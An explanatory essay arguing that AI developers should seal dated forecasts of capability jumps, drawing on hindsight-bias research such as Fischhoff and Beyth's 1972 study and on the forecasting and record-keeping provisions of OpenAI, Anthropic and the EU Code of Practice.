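# Sealed forecasts at AI developers: recording predictions of capability jumps so that hindsight cannot rewrite them

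## The 1972 experiment on remembered forecasts and the practice it suggests

A sealed forecast is a dated prediction that is kept hidden for a time and stored so that anyone could later detect a change to it. An AI developer (a company that trains the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI) could use one to record what it expects of its next model, then open it after people have tested the model. Psychologists have found that people who learn how something turned out tend to remember having expected it, which is the reason to seal a forecast in advance.

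Hindsight bias, or the knew-it-all-along effect, is people's tendency, once they know an outcome, to overestimate how likely they had thought it was. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012), a review of a field that already had more than 800 papers, gives the example of a voter who in August 2008 puts Barack Obama's chance of winning the US presidency at about 60%. After he wins in November, the voter decides that his chance in August was at least 80%. If the voter also reports having said 80% in August, that figure is a remembered probability, which is one a person later recalls or reconstructs, as opposed to the one on record.

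Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Someone who says "70%" about a hundred different events is well calibrated if about seventy of them occur. Overconfidence means giving probabilities that are more extreme, or ranges that are narrower, than the results justify. It differs from optimism. A developer that feels almost certain its next model will score between 40 and 45 on a test, and then sees it score 70, was overconfident even though it underestimated the model.

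A capability jump is a rise in what a new model can do that exceeds the earlier trend by a margin the developer fixed in advance. Suppose the trend from past models predicts a score of 60 for the next one, and the developer has set the margin at 10 points. A score of 75 would be a jump, while a score of 66 would be a good result within the margin. The developer sets the margin beforehand because people who already know the result can easily redraw the trend to fit it.

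### How Fischhoff and Beyth tested memory for forecasts

The research grew out of a complaint by the psychologist Paul Meehl, who had noticed that clinicians, once they heard how a case ended, claimed to have known it would end that way. Scientific American's *The perils of hindsight judgment* describes how Baruch Fischhoff, then a graduate student at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, came across Meehl's paper and wondered how widespread the habit was.

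*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 1975) reported three experiments on how learning an outcome changes people's judgment of how likely it was. People read short accounts of unfamiliar cases, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, each with four possible outcomes. Fischhoff told some readers that one of the four had occurred and told others nothing about the ending. Readers who were told an outcome gave it a higher probability, whether or not it was likely and whether or not it had really happened. They were largely unaware of this influence. When asked to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, they overestimated what they would have known, and they also overestimated what other readers knew.

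Raising a probability after the fact can be justified, though. Suppose someone draws four balls from an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue, putting each one back, and gets two of each colour. The fifth draw then looks like an even chance. If it comes out blue, it is reasonable to think that the urn holds somewhat more blue than red, and so that blue was the better bet before the draw. For most real events, nobody has a model of how the outcome was produced, so nobody can work out how much of the upward revision is justified. Testing people's memory of their forecasts is cleaner, because later events cannot change what they wrote.

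Fischhoff and Beyth ran that test on President Richard Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in the first half of 1972, and published the results in *I Knew It Would Happen* (1974), a technical report for two US military research agencies. They wrote fifteen possible outcomes for each trip, meant to cover most areas of likely activity and draw a wide range of probability estimates. The China list included a meeting between Nixon and Mao, a permanent US diplomatic mission in Peking without diplomatic recognition, and an announcement by Nixon that the trip had been a success. The Soviet list included a joint space programme and the arrest of a group of Soviet Jews trying to speak with Nixon.

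The subjects were students in three university classes in Israel. Before a trip they gave each outcome a probability from 0 to 100%. Nobody told them they would be asked about these numbers again. After the trip an experimenter returned, handed out the same list in a different order and asked the students to fill it in again, "giving the same probabilities which you gave then". Students who could not remember a number were to give the one they would have given on the eve of the trip. The new order kept them from copying a remembered pattern, such as three answers of 0% at the bottom of the page.

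After collecting these answers, the experimenters handed out a third questionnaire, which asked what each student believed had happened. For every outcome, the student chose one of four answers: it occurred and the press reported it, it did not occur, it occurred without publicity, or "I don't know". Asking this last hid the purpose of the study during the recall task. The students often disagreed with one another and with the press about what had happened, so Fischhoff and Beyth compared each student's memory with that student's own belief about the outcome.

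The experiment had five groups, which differed in the trip they were asked about and in the time between forecast and recall. Groups II and IV were the same people answering about different trips. Group V was made up of students who had made forecasts in February, missed the second session, and answered by post in October.

| Group | Trip | Forecast | Recall | Mostly remembered higher, for events they believed happened | Mostly remembered lower, for events they believed did not |
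|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | China | 20 February | 5 March | 71% | 65% |
| II | China | 20 February | 11 June | 81% | 41% |
| III | Soviet Union | 23 May | 6 June | 64% | 62% |
| IV | Soviet Union | 20 February | 11 June | 86% | 38% |
| V | Soviet Union | 20 February | about 15 October | 85% | 71% |

### What the students remembered

The percentages show which way students' errors leaned, but not how large the errors were or how often students remembered correctly. For each outcome, the researchers compared a student's original forecast with the one the student remembered. If the student believed the event had happened, a higher remembered number counted for the hypothesis and a lower one against it. If the student believed it had not happened, the reverse applied. The researchers left out exact matches and forecasts that could not move in the predicted direction, such as 100% for an event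 that then occurred. A student supported the hypothesis if more shifts counted for it than against it.

With the groups combined, about three quarters of the students mostly remembered higher probabilities than they had given for events they believed had happened. Random errors would put the figure at about half, and chance is a very poor explanation of the difference (z = 4.54, where anything beyond about 2 is conventionally significant). For events they believed had not happened, 57% mostly remembered lower probabilities than they had given, which is close enough to half that chance could explain it (z = 1.08). In Groups II and IV the pattern was reversed, and about 60% remembered giving these events higher probabilities than they had.

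For events that happened, the bias seems to have become more common with time. Among students who waited months before recalling their forecasts, 84% showed it, against 67% of those who waited two weeks. Fischhoff and Beyth describe the longer wait as three to six months, although Group V's was nearly eight. The difference is only suggestive, because it falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (z = 1.945) and the longer-wait figure counts the students in Groups II and IV twice. For events that did not happen, the share fell from 64% after two weeks to about half after the longer wait. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence later described these findings to its analysts, whose work also consists largely of making estimates that people will later look back on.

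The report also allows a rough estimate of how far the numbers moved. Fischhoff and Beyth took all the forecasts of a given value, say 20%, found the median probability that people later remembered for them, and fitted a straight line through those medians. With *x* as the original forecast and *y* as the remembered one, both in per cent, the lines are

- *y* = 54 + 0.37*x* for events people believed had happened
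- *y* = 7 + 0.63*x* for events people believed had not happened.

A forecast of 20% is remembered as about 61% (54 + 7.4) if the event happens and about 20% (7 + 12.6) if it does not. A forecast of 50% becomes about 73% or 39%, depending on the outcome. A forecast of 80% barely moves if the event happens (84%) but drops to 57% if it does not. For events that happen, the upward shift equals 54 − 0.63*x*, so it is largest for those people had thought least likely. An unexpected capability jump would be such a case.

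These lines run through medians, some of which rest on five judgements or fewer. The students who made the judgements had no stake in having been right. Staff at a company have minutes, emails and colleagues to remind them what they predicted, but they also have reputations to protect, and we can't tell from the Nixon data which influence would be stronger. The 61% is therefore an illustration of what might happen at an AI developer, not an estimate.

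The students' original forecasts were fairly well calibrated, except for events they thought very unlikely. They judged that 10% of the events to which they had given no chance had happened, as had 16% of those to which they had given a 5% chance. These surprises were largely missing from their remembered forecasts, in which very few events given less than a 30% chance had, in their view, happened. A researcher who had only the remembered forecasts would have concluded that the students were rarely surprised.

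### Stating a forecast gave little protection

Some students attended the second session but had missed the first, so they had never made a forecast. Fischhoff and Beyth asked them what probabilities they would have given just before the trip. Sixty-four answered about China and 27 about the Soviet Union. The researchers compared their answers with the median forecasts of the students who had made them.

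The results were much the same. Around two thirds of these students mostly gave inflated probabilities to events they believed had happened, and somewhat over half gave deflated ones to events they believed had not happened. Fischhoff and Beyth found little sign that writing down a number fixes it, or even the reasoning behind it, in the mind. They acknowledge that the comparison is weak, because the sample was smaller, the benchmark was other people's forecasts, and absence from class, not random assignment, decided who had made a forecast. It could have missed a modest benefit, but it would probably have revealed a strong protective effect, and the students who *had* stated forecasts showed, if anything, slightly more bias.

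The most important finding for a forecasting practice is that writing predictions down helps only if someone keeps the record and goes back to it. The essay *Hindsight bias*, on the rationality forum LessWrong, gives the usual advice: "You have to write down your predictions in advance." The students in the 1972 experiment did this, but they handed in their questionnaires and never saw them again, and their memories of the predictions still drifted.

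Later work suggests that feeling you remember well doesn't protect against hindsight bias either. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022) told 90 people about hindsight bias, then gave them short scenarios with two possible outcomes. Before they knew how a scenario ended, participants gave the actual outcome a probability of 49.8% on average. After they learned the ending and were asked to answer as if they didn't know it, they gave it 62.8%.

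About two weeks later, 64 of them judged the scenarios again, along with two new ones. For each scenario, they also said whether they just knew it or remembered their earlier answers exactly. The average estimate was 43% for new scenarios, about 11 points higher where people knew the scenario, and about 25 points higher where they claimed exact memory. Only 36 responses fell into that last group, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, the largest shift occurred where people claimed exact memory, which should have brought their estimates down towards the original forecasts.

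### Anchoring and the loss of surprise

Fischhoff and Beyth explain their result by anchoring, the habit of starting an estimate from a convenient value and adjusting it too little. They describe two ways a person might try to recover a forgotten forecast, both of which anchoring distorts. The person might try to return to their earlier state of mind and ask how likely the event looked then. But they now know the outcome and can easily imagine the steps that led to it, so they cannot fully recover that state of mind. Or they might start with how likely the event seems today and lower that figure to allow for hindsight, but they lower it too little. Either way, the answer falls between the original forecast and the present view.

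This account alone does not explain why events that failed to happen had so little effect. Fischhoff and Beyth offer several guesses. People may barely register that something did not occur, since news and history consist mostly of things that did. Nixon's trips were also known for producing less than observers had hoped, so some of the non-events may have been memorable surprises. And before the China trip, there was a real chance it would be cancelled, which would have ruled out every outcome on the list. Students looking back may have forgotten that doubt and raised all their estimates a little. This last point also applies to AI, because a forecast about a model's abilities may include some chance that the developer delays or abandons the model, and that uncertainty is easy to forget once the model is out.

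Why should any of this matter to a forecaster? Fischhoff and Beyth answer with an example. Someone gives an event a 30% chance, is unprepared when it happens, and later remembers having said 50%. The person concludes that the forecast was reasonable and the preparation was at fault, and resolves to be ready the next time something looks 50% likely. The next surprise, however, will again be something that looks 30% likely, and the person will again be unprepared. With the true number in hand, the lesson would have been that the available evidence settles less than it seems to, and that a good many surprises are on their way. (Their own fitted line, incidentally, would turn a 30% forecast into 65%, so the example is a mild one.)

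They had measured distorted memory, not poor learning, and they called the link between the two a speculation. Fischhoff still holds a version of this argument. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), he treats the bias as a form of overconfidence, because people who underrate how much an event has taught them also underrate how much they have left to learn. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment on horse-race bets that gives some support for a connection with confidence. After researchers nudged people into hindsight bias, those people felt more confident about similar bets and were more willing to make them.

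Other psychologists think the worry is misplaced. In *Hindsight Bias*, an overview of the field, Blank, Musch and Pohl (2007) describe a rival view that the bias is a natural by-product of learning. On this view, people who update their beliefs as they learn new facts have little reason to remember the outdated beliefs as well. They also note that surprisingly little research directly addresses which side is right.

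The two views conflict less than they appear to, because the old forecast matters for some purposes and not others. When a developer predicts what its next model will do, it should use everything it has learned, and an overwritten memory of the old forecast does no harm. But to know how far to trust its own forecasts, it needs the old numbers, because the gap between them and the results is the only evidence it has. Roese and Vohs similarly say that hindsight is useful when people apply it to present actions and future plans, but goes wrong when they use it to judge what someone could have known in the past.

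### How solid the finding is

The 1972 study was small and somewhat untidy by current standards. Only 53% of the students who made forecasts were present for the second questionnaire. The researchers wrote to the rest, and those who replied became Group V. The group with the longest wait therefore consisted of students who had missed a class and then answered a letter.

Some of the report's figures are inconsistent. The number of people from Group I at the second session is 26 in the text and 29 in the table of results. The lower number fits the 53% attendance figure and the combined total of 116, but the same table lists 28 people from that group as either supporting the hypothesis or not. For events believed to have happened, the separate groups add up to 78 students whose results supported the hypothesis and 25 whose results went against it, while the combined row has 74 and 26. The share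 supporting the hypothesis is about three quarters on either count, so the overall finding is unchanged, but these discrepancies are a reason not to rely on the exact percentages.

The result owes its standing to later work. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, pooled 122 studies and found a small average effect, a correlation of 0.17. They estimated that the bias might change the decisions of anywhere from no one to an upper limit of 7–27% of people, with the limit depending on the task and the kind of outcome. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, pooled 95 studies and found a *d* of 0.39, where *d* is the gap between two sets of judgements in units of their standard deviation. The two estimates are close, since a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a *d* of roughly 0.35. A *d* of 0.39 means that a randomly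 chosen judgement made with knowledge of the outcome would favour the actual outcome more strongly than one made without it about 61% of the time.

Guilbault and colleagues also found smaller effects for real-world events and case histories than for almanac questions (such as the height of a tower or the distance between two cities). A forecast about an AI model is closer to a real-world event, so the average effect may overstate the hindsight bias a developer should expect.

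Attempts to repeat the classic experiments have had mixed results. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen and colleagues (2021) closely repeated the second of Fischhoff's 1975 experiments, in which people try to ignore the outcome, with 890 participants. They found a clear bias, with a *d* of 0.60 according to *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's public atlas of replications. In *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) registered their plan in advance and ran the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil. They found no significant difference between judgements made with and without the outcome, and a *d* of only 0.12 when they pooled all the comparisons. FORRT lists another failed replication, by Pinto in 2024, but its topic and the wording of its result match the Brazilian study so closely that both may describe the same data.

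These replications all used what psychologists call the hypothetical design, in which people judge *as if* they did not know the outcome. It usually compares separate groups. Fischhoff and Beyth used the memory design, in which the same people answer before and after, which resembles a developer looking back at its own forecast. Recent evidence for the memory design is better. Salmen and colleagues found a before-and-after shift of *d* = 0.52, although their participants gave a fresh judgement and did not try to recall the old one. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, 399 people recalled how confident they had been before a task, and their memories had shifted towards how well they actually did (*d* = 0.36).

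A developer has no good reason to assume that its researchers are immune to hindsight bias. Experts might show less of it than students, because their first forecasts should be more accurate, which leaves less room for drift, and because they may recall their reasoning better. The 1991 meta-analysis did find less bias among experts, but Roese and Vohs point out that the 2004 one used a stricter definition of expertise and found no relation.

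### Three forms of the bias

"I knew it all along" can mean several things, and a written record can be used to check only some of them. Roese and Vohs distinguish three forms of hindsight bias: memory distortion, a false recollection of one's own earlier judgement ("I said it would happen"); inevitability, a belief about the world ("It had to happen"); and foreseeability, a belief about one's own abilities ("I knew it would happen"). Fischhoff and Beyth measured only memory distortion.

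The forms of hindsight bias can even move in opposite directions. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, after learning an outcome, people rated it as less foreseeable and less inevitable than they had before, but their memory of what they had expected still shifted towards what happened.

Suppose a developer opens its record after a capability jump and finds that it had given the jump a 20% chance. The record disproves any claim that the developer had said 60%, but a manager could still insist that the jump was bound to happen and that the forecasting team had missed plain signs of it. That argument would be easier to check if the forecast included its reasons and the evidence available at the time, though these could hardly end it.

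Motives also affect hindsight. After a bad outcome, some people claim they saw it coming and others insist that nobody could have. Roese and Vohs report studies that found each reaction. One proposed explanation is that people who had some control over a failure, and feel responsible for it, tend to call it unforeseeable, while bystanders tend to call it obvious. If a new model turned out to have a dangerous ability that its maker had not announced, the maker's staff would be the ones who feel responsible. They might then remember a forecast of 40% as 10%, the reverse of the error the Nixon study would predict. A dated record of the forecast is equally useful against both errors.

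### The proposed practice

In the 1972 experiment, the experimenters kept the questionnaires, so the students' forecasts stayed on record however the students later remembered them. At an AI developer, the people who make the forecasts also keep the files, write the announcements and remember the meetings, so the proposal is to use a sealed record in place of the experimenters. Before anyone can know the results, the developer writes down what it expects of its next model, including the probability of a capability jump. It adds a resolution rule that states how the forecast will be judged right or wrong, and by whom. The rule is needed because people can disagree about what happened, as the students did about what Nixon's trips had produced. The developer then seals the record so that outsiders cannot read it and insiders cannot alter it without leaving a trace. Once the model's results are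 in, it opens the record and compares the forecast with them. Unlike the students, who did not know they would be asked about their forecasts again, the developer's staff would know from the start that the record would be opened. That might make them remember their forecasts better, and it might also make them more careful about what they write down, but the 1972 experiment did not test either effect.

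## What AI developers already forecast and put on record

Parts of the proposed practice already exist. AI developers predict how a model will perform before they finish training it, a European code calls for estimates of when their models will become more dangerous, and Anthropic publishes dated goals and grades itself on them. Whether such a record could correct anyone's memory depends on who made the forecast, when they finalized it, who can see it, and whether an outsider could detect a later change.

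### OpenAI's registered predictions for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two early predictions about GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released that year. The training run was too large for much trial and error, so OpenAI trained far smaller models with the same methods and extrapolated from their results.

The first concerned the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of a text. Loss tends to fall smoothly as a developer uses more compute, which is the total amount of calculation that goes into training. OpenAI fitted the curve

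*L*(*C*) = *aC*ᵇ + *c*

where *C* is compute and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants estimated from the small models. Since *b* is negative, the first term shrinks as compute grows, and *c* is the loss that would remain however much compute the developer used. The small models had at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made this prediction shortly after the main run started, without using any partial results, and it proved very accurate.

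Loss reveals little about what a model can do, so OpenAI also predicted results on HumanEval, a set of problems that ask for short programs in Python. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. This time the small models had at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the curve was

−E[log(pass rate)] = *αC*⁻ᵏ

where E means the average over a group of problems, and *α* and *k* are positive constants. The left side is zero for a model that always succeeds and rises as it fails more often. According to the formula, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the left side by the same fraction. Suppose that fraction is 0.6 and a small model typically passes 10% of the time, which makes the left side 2.3. Three tenfold increases bring it down to about 0.5, which corresponds to a pass rate of about 61%.

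The method works only where small models sometimes succeed, because a pass rate too low to measure cannot be extrapolated. OpenAI therefore set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It published a graph for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very close. OpenAI reported that its predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

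The omitted problems matter most for studying capability jumps, because the clearest case of a jump is a model suddenly solving problems that its predecessors never could. OpenAI also published its prediction as a single curve, with no range or probability, so readers can see that the result was close to the curve but cannot tell how surprised OpenAI would have been by a miss.

OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. Its example was a test called Hindsight Neglect, in which a model must judge from the odds whether a bet was worth taking, regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had done worse on this test than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

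OpenAI wrote that it had registered its HumanEval predictions before training finished, using only information available before training began. Outsiders have to take both claims on trust. OpenAI did not explain where it had registered the predictions or who else had a copy. In medicine, by contrast, researchers register a trial by filing its plan in a public database, where anyone can look up the date and the original wording. A developer can watch a model improve during training, so if it registers a prediction partway through, readers must rely on its assurance that nobody used what they had seen.

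The public saw the prediction and the result together, after the fact, so it could not tell from them whether someone had adjusted the curve. None of this suggests that OpenAI changed its predictions, which may well have been recorded in a dated internal file.

OpenAI planned to go further by registering predictions "across various capabilities before large model training begins", and it hoped other developers would adopt the same goal. It is unclear how far OpenAI has carried out this plan.

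### The forecasts in the EU's Code of Practice

The European Union comes closest to requiring capability forecasts. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced models, who can follow a voluntary code to show that they comply. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories to the full code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

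*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires each signatory to write a framework explaining how it will assess and limit "systemic" risks, such as a model that helps people build biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks. For each risk, the developer normally defines measurable levels of capability, called tiers, and at least one tier must be beyond what its models can do now.

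The forecast is in Measure 1.1, point (2)(c). For every risk with tiers, the developer estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must explain its reasons, assumptions and uncertainties. It may also draw on surveys and combined forecasts that it produces with other developers.

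METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, includes a form for estimating when a model will reach a capability tier in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). The form has blanks for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. A developer that entered 4, 9 and 20 months would be giving a 10% chance of reaching the tier within four months, a 50% chance within nine, and a 90% chance within twenty. A model reaches METR's sample tier for cyberattacks if it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours.

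The Code would also accept an estimate of "between early 2027 and late 2028". That is much less useful, because readers cannot tell whether the developer was 50% or 95% sure, so they cannot later judge whether it was overconfident.

Even a good timeline estimate is not quite a forecast of a capability jump, because a model can pass a tier through steady progress or jump well ahead of the trend and still be below the next tier. Measure 7.3 of the Code, which covers the report a developer must write about each model, is closer to such a forecast. In that report, the developer describes how its future models may differ from its current ones in what they can do and how they tend to behave. But a "high-level description" is enough, and under the Code, information about future developments is subject to change.

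Measure 3.1 also mentions forecasting but doesn't require it. Developers must gather background information about each risk, and the measure lists eight possible methods, from web searches to interviews. One is to forecast general trends in areas such as computing power, data, energy use and the efficiency of algorithms.

### Who could check the European forecasts

The Code has stronger rules on record-keeping than on forecasting. A developer must give the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these companies, an unredacted copy of its framework within five business days of approving it. The same deadline applies to every update, which must carry a version number, a date, and an account of what changed and why. If a developer altered an old estimate in its own files, the AI Office could find the change by comparing those files with its copy.

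The AI Office also has some ways to follow up. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

The timing of these estimates is a weakness. A developer must approve its framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market, and by then it will usually have tested the model thoroughly. It must also keep the framework up to date. A developer could therefore learn from its own tests that a new model passes the next tier, revise its estimate to match, and record the revision correctly. The previous version of the framework would still contain the old estimate, but someone would have to look for it.

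The Code does not require developers to do that. The yearly review of a framework covers whether its procedures are suitable and whether the developer has followed them, but not whether its past timelines were right. The Code does create one indirect incentive, because developers must leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and that margin should allow for uncertainties including the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A developer that had kept and checked its old estimates would know how large a margin it needed.

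Samwald and colleagues point out that information about the lead-up to a serious incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a developer learns of the incident, so developers should document it beforehand. Signatories to the Code must keep what they gather about incidents for at least five years. The same reasoning would apply to forecasts, but the Code's retention rules do not mention timeline estimates that have since been replaced.

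The public sees far less than the AI Office. Developers publish only a summary of their frameworks, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They may also remove commercially sensitive material. A company might well remove its timeline for the next dangerous capability, since competitors could learn from it how fast the company expects to move.

Pooling forecasts is one way around that problem. On 27 March 2026, the taskforce of the Code's signatories, chaired by the AI Office, discussed pooling anonymised forecasts and a role for the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and combine predictions. There is no public sign of a decision since. The taskforce met again on 17 July, but CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), a civil society project's summary of that meeting, covers other subjects.

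A pooled forecast might give regulators a better estimate, but it would do little to reduce hindsight bias inside a company. Suppose five developers submit median estimates of 6, 8, 9, 10 and 30 months, and the published figure is the middle one, 9. If models reach the tier after eight months, the forecast looks good, and staff at the developer that submitted 30 can remember roughly agreeing with it. To correct that memory, someone would have to keep a record of which developer submitted which estimate.

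### What the published frameworks contain

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarizes the framework the company prepared under the Code and also serves as the framework that California law requires. It defines three tiers for each of three risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and loss of control over a model. A model in the top cyber tier, for example, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

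The summary contains no estimate of when OpenAI will reach any of these tiers. It also has no provision for registering predictions before a training run, which OpenAI had planned in 2023 to do. The full version may include timelines, since the Code requires them there but lets developers leave them out of the summary. OpenAI does promise to publish a log of material changes within 30 days, so outsiders can follow changes to the tiers.

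The tiers would also be awkward to use for scoring a forecast. OpenAI sets test scores in advance that indicate when a model may have reached a new tier, but the final decision is a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. That may be sensible for safety, because no single test captures a dangerous ability, but it gives the forecasters or their colleagues some room to decide whether the forecast came true.

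Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) introduced a Frontier Compliance Framework to cover the company's legal obligations, while the company's Responsible Scaling Policy remains a voluntary statement of how it manages catastrophic risks. Any estimates the European Code requires would belong with the legal documents, so Anthropic may make them even though the voluntary policy does not include them.

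### Anthropic's threshold and "the rate we'd expect"

Hindsight matters differently for Anthropic's voluntary policy because one of its thresholds depends on what the company expected. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, treats AI research as largely automated by AI if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has accelerated dramatically for reasons that probably involve automation.

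Progress counts as dramatic only if it is twice as fast as "the rate we'd expect" and twice as fast as the fastest sustained progress Anthropic has observed without significant help from AI, measured over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling, in a way that points to further acceleration.

In Anthropic's example of the doubling, compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two normal years would give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so making that gain in one year would be progress at double speed.

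The threshold for double speed is the square of the expected gain, so small errors in remembering that expectation matter a good deal. Suppose the gain over a year is 90-fold. If staff had expected a ninefold gain, the threshold is 81-fold, and the year counts as more than double speed. But if they later remember expecting a tenfold gain, the threshold rises to 100-fold and the same year falls short. Hindsight bias would push their memories in this direction.

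Progress must double both the past rate and the expected rate to meet the threshold. The past rate rests on measured results, which are harder to misremember. Even if Anthropic's staff later remember expecting less progress than they really did, the threshold cannot fall below twice the past rate. But there is no comparable limit on how far the threshold can rise if they remember expecting more. The policy gives no figure for the expected rate (the ninefold gain is only an illustration) and does not require Anthropic to record one in advance.

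An earlier wording avoided this difficulty because it didn't depend on anyone's expectations. In version 3.0, from February 2026, the test was whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". People could still argue about how to measure progress in those years. Anthropic revised the threshold in April because readers could take it to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity, when it meant a doubling of progress.

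Anthropic revised the threshold again in July to exclude cases where overall progress is steady or slowing but would have been far slower without AI tools. It reasoned that the opposing forces might continue to cancel out, and added that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". These changes have reasonable explanations, and Anthropic published them. They also show how much a threshold can change within five months even when everyone acts in good faith, which is a reason to record what the company expects under each wording.

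A model that crosses this threshold counts as "highly capable", and if Anthropic then publishes a risk report with important parts removed, it must have at least one outside reviewer examine the full version. Anthropic's own leaders decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. They would be comparing the company's progress with its expectations, and only the progress has an independent record.

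### Anthropic's roadmap, reports and archive

Anthropic has better records of its plans. It publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, which it calls "public goals against which we will openly grade our progress". It promises to try not to weaken goals merely because it cannot meet them, and to keep old roadmaps online. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had met two goals by launching a set of ambitious research projects on security and completing an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards.

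These statements describe what the company will do, and it largely controls whether they come true. Meeting every goal would show that Anthropic is good at planning its own work, but not that it can foresee what its next model will be able to do. Still, the roadmap shows that a developer can publish a target, leave the old version in place and report on the result.

Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which describes its models' abilities, its safeguards and the remaining risk as of a stated date. Each report must explain any goals the company missed and any departures from the practices it described last time, but it does not have to compare earlier expectations about capabilities with what happened. The reports would be more useful for judging forecasts than for making them, because they record what Anthropic believed about its models on a particular day. At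 least 200 employees receive the full text, so many people could notice if it were later rewritten.

Past versions of the policy are on Anthropic's website, several with a markup showing every change from the previous version. Because Anthropic runs this archive, a reader could detect an altered file only by comparing it with a copy from elsewhere. Such copies almost certainly exist for a well-known public document, but an unpublished forecast lacks that protection.

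As part of its preparations for automated research, Anthropic also plans to collect logs of all critical AI development work in one place and use AI to search them for security threats, dangerous behaviour by staff or AI systems, and training that departs from the company's published principles. It calls this state "eyes on everything". The logs might eventually also show when someone wrote a forecast and whether anyone edited it. But Anthropic does not say in its policy that the logs would be tamper-evident (built so that any change can be detected), and the company would be keeping the logs used to check its own forecasts.

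Anthropic has described why it does not rely more on capability forecasts. Its first policy, from 2023, included a sixfold "scaling buffer" so that tests would give warning before a larger model became dangerous. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this margin, and that its techniques could not predict the margin with confidence. It had used observations and rough predictions instead. It considered the risk minimal while capabilities improved smoothly, but warned that "quantitative predictions may become necessary" later. The revised policy required informal estimates of how further scaling would affect a model's abilities, but version 3.4 no longer does.

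### No published commitment to sealed forecasts

In each case the developer makes the forecast or sets the goal itself, but some records would hold up better than others in a dispute.

| Record | When the developer fixes it | Who can see it | Could an outsider detect a later change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's HumanEval predictions for GPT-4 | Before training finished | The public, but only alongside the results | No, because no earlier copy is public |
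| Timeline estimates under the EU Code | At least two weeks before release, with later updates | The AI Office; the public may see a summary | The AI Office could, by comparing versions |
| Anthropic's expected rate of progress | No set date | Nobody outside, unless Anthropic publishes it | No |
| Anthropic's roadmap goals | On publication | The public, with some parts removed | Yes, for the public parts, with an independent copy |

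None of the developers' documents described above contains a commitment to sealed forecasts. They do not provide for publishing a digital fingerprint of a hidden prediction, leaving a copy with an independent custodian, or opening the prediction on a set date. The European system comes closest because a body outside the company holds a dated copy, but its purpose is supervision and the public may never see the forecast. A developer could also be sealing forecasts privately, and its staff might benefit, but it could not prove this later unless someone outside the company had received evidence at the time.

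## Writing forecasts that can be settled, and fixing them early enough

A developer that sealed the sentence "we expect our next model to be much better" would gain nothing by opening it later, because almost any result would fit. Staff have to turn the expectation into a question that the results can answer in only one way, and seal their forecast before they see any of those results.

### From an expectation to a question

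Forecasters must first say which model they mean. In November 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply to use Mythos. A forecast that "Claude 5.2" will pass a hacking test could come true for Mythos but fail for Fable because Fable's safeguards block the attempt.

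A forecast also needs to specify the test. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, uses "evaluation" to mean the whole process of measuring a model, including the test conditions, tasks and grading. A change to any of these can change the score. One such condition is the model's effort setting. *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a page by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, lists 44 minutes and $26.54 per task at the highest setting. If a developer forecast a score without mentioning cost, its staff could later argue about whether a run capped at $5 per task counted. The software and prompts around a model matter too, so Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) gives separate forecasts for agents (models that carry out tasks using tools) with and without heavy optimisation of the software and prompts.

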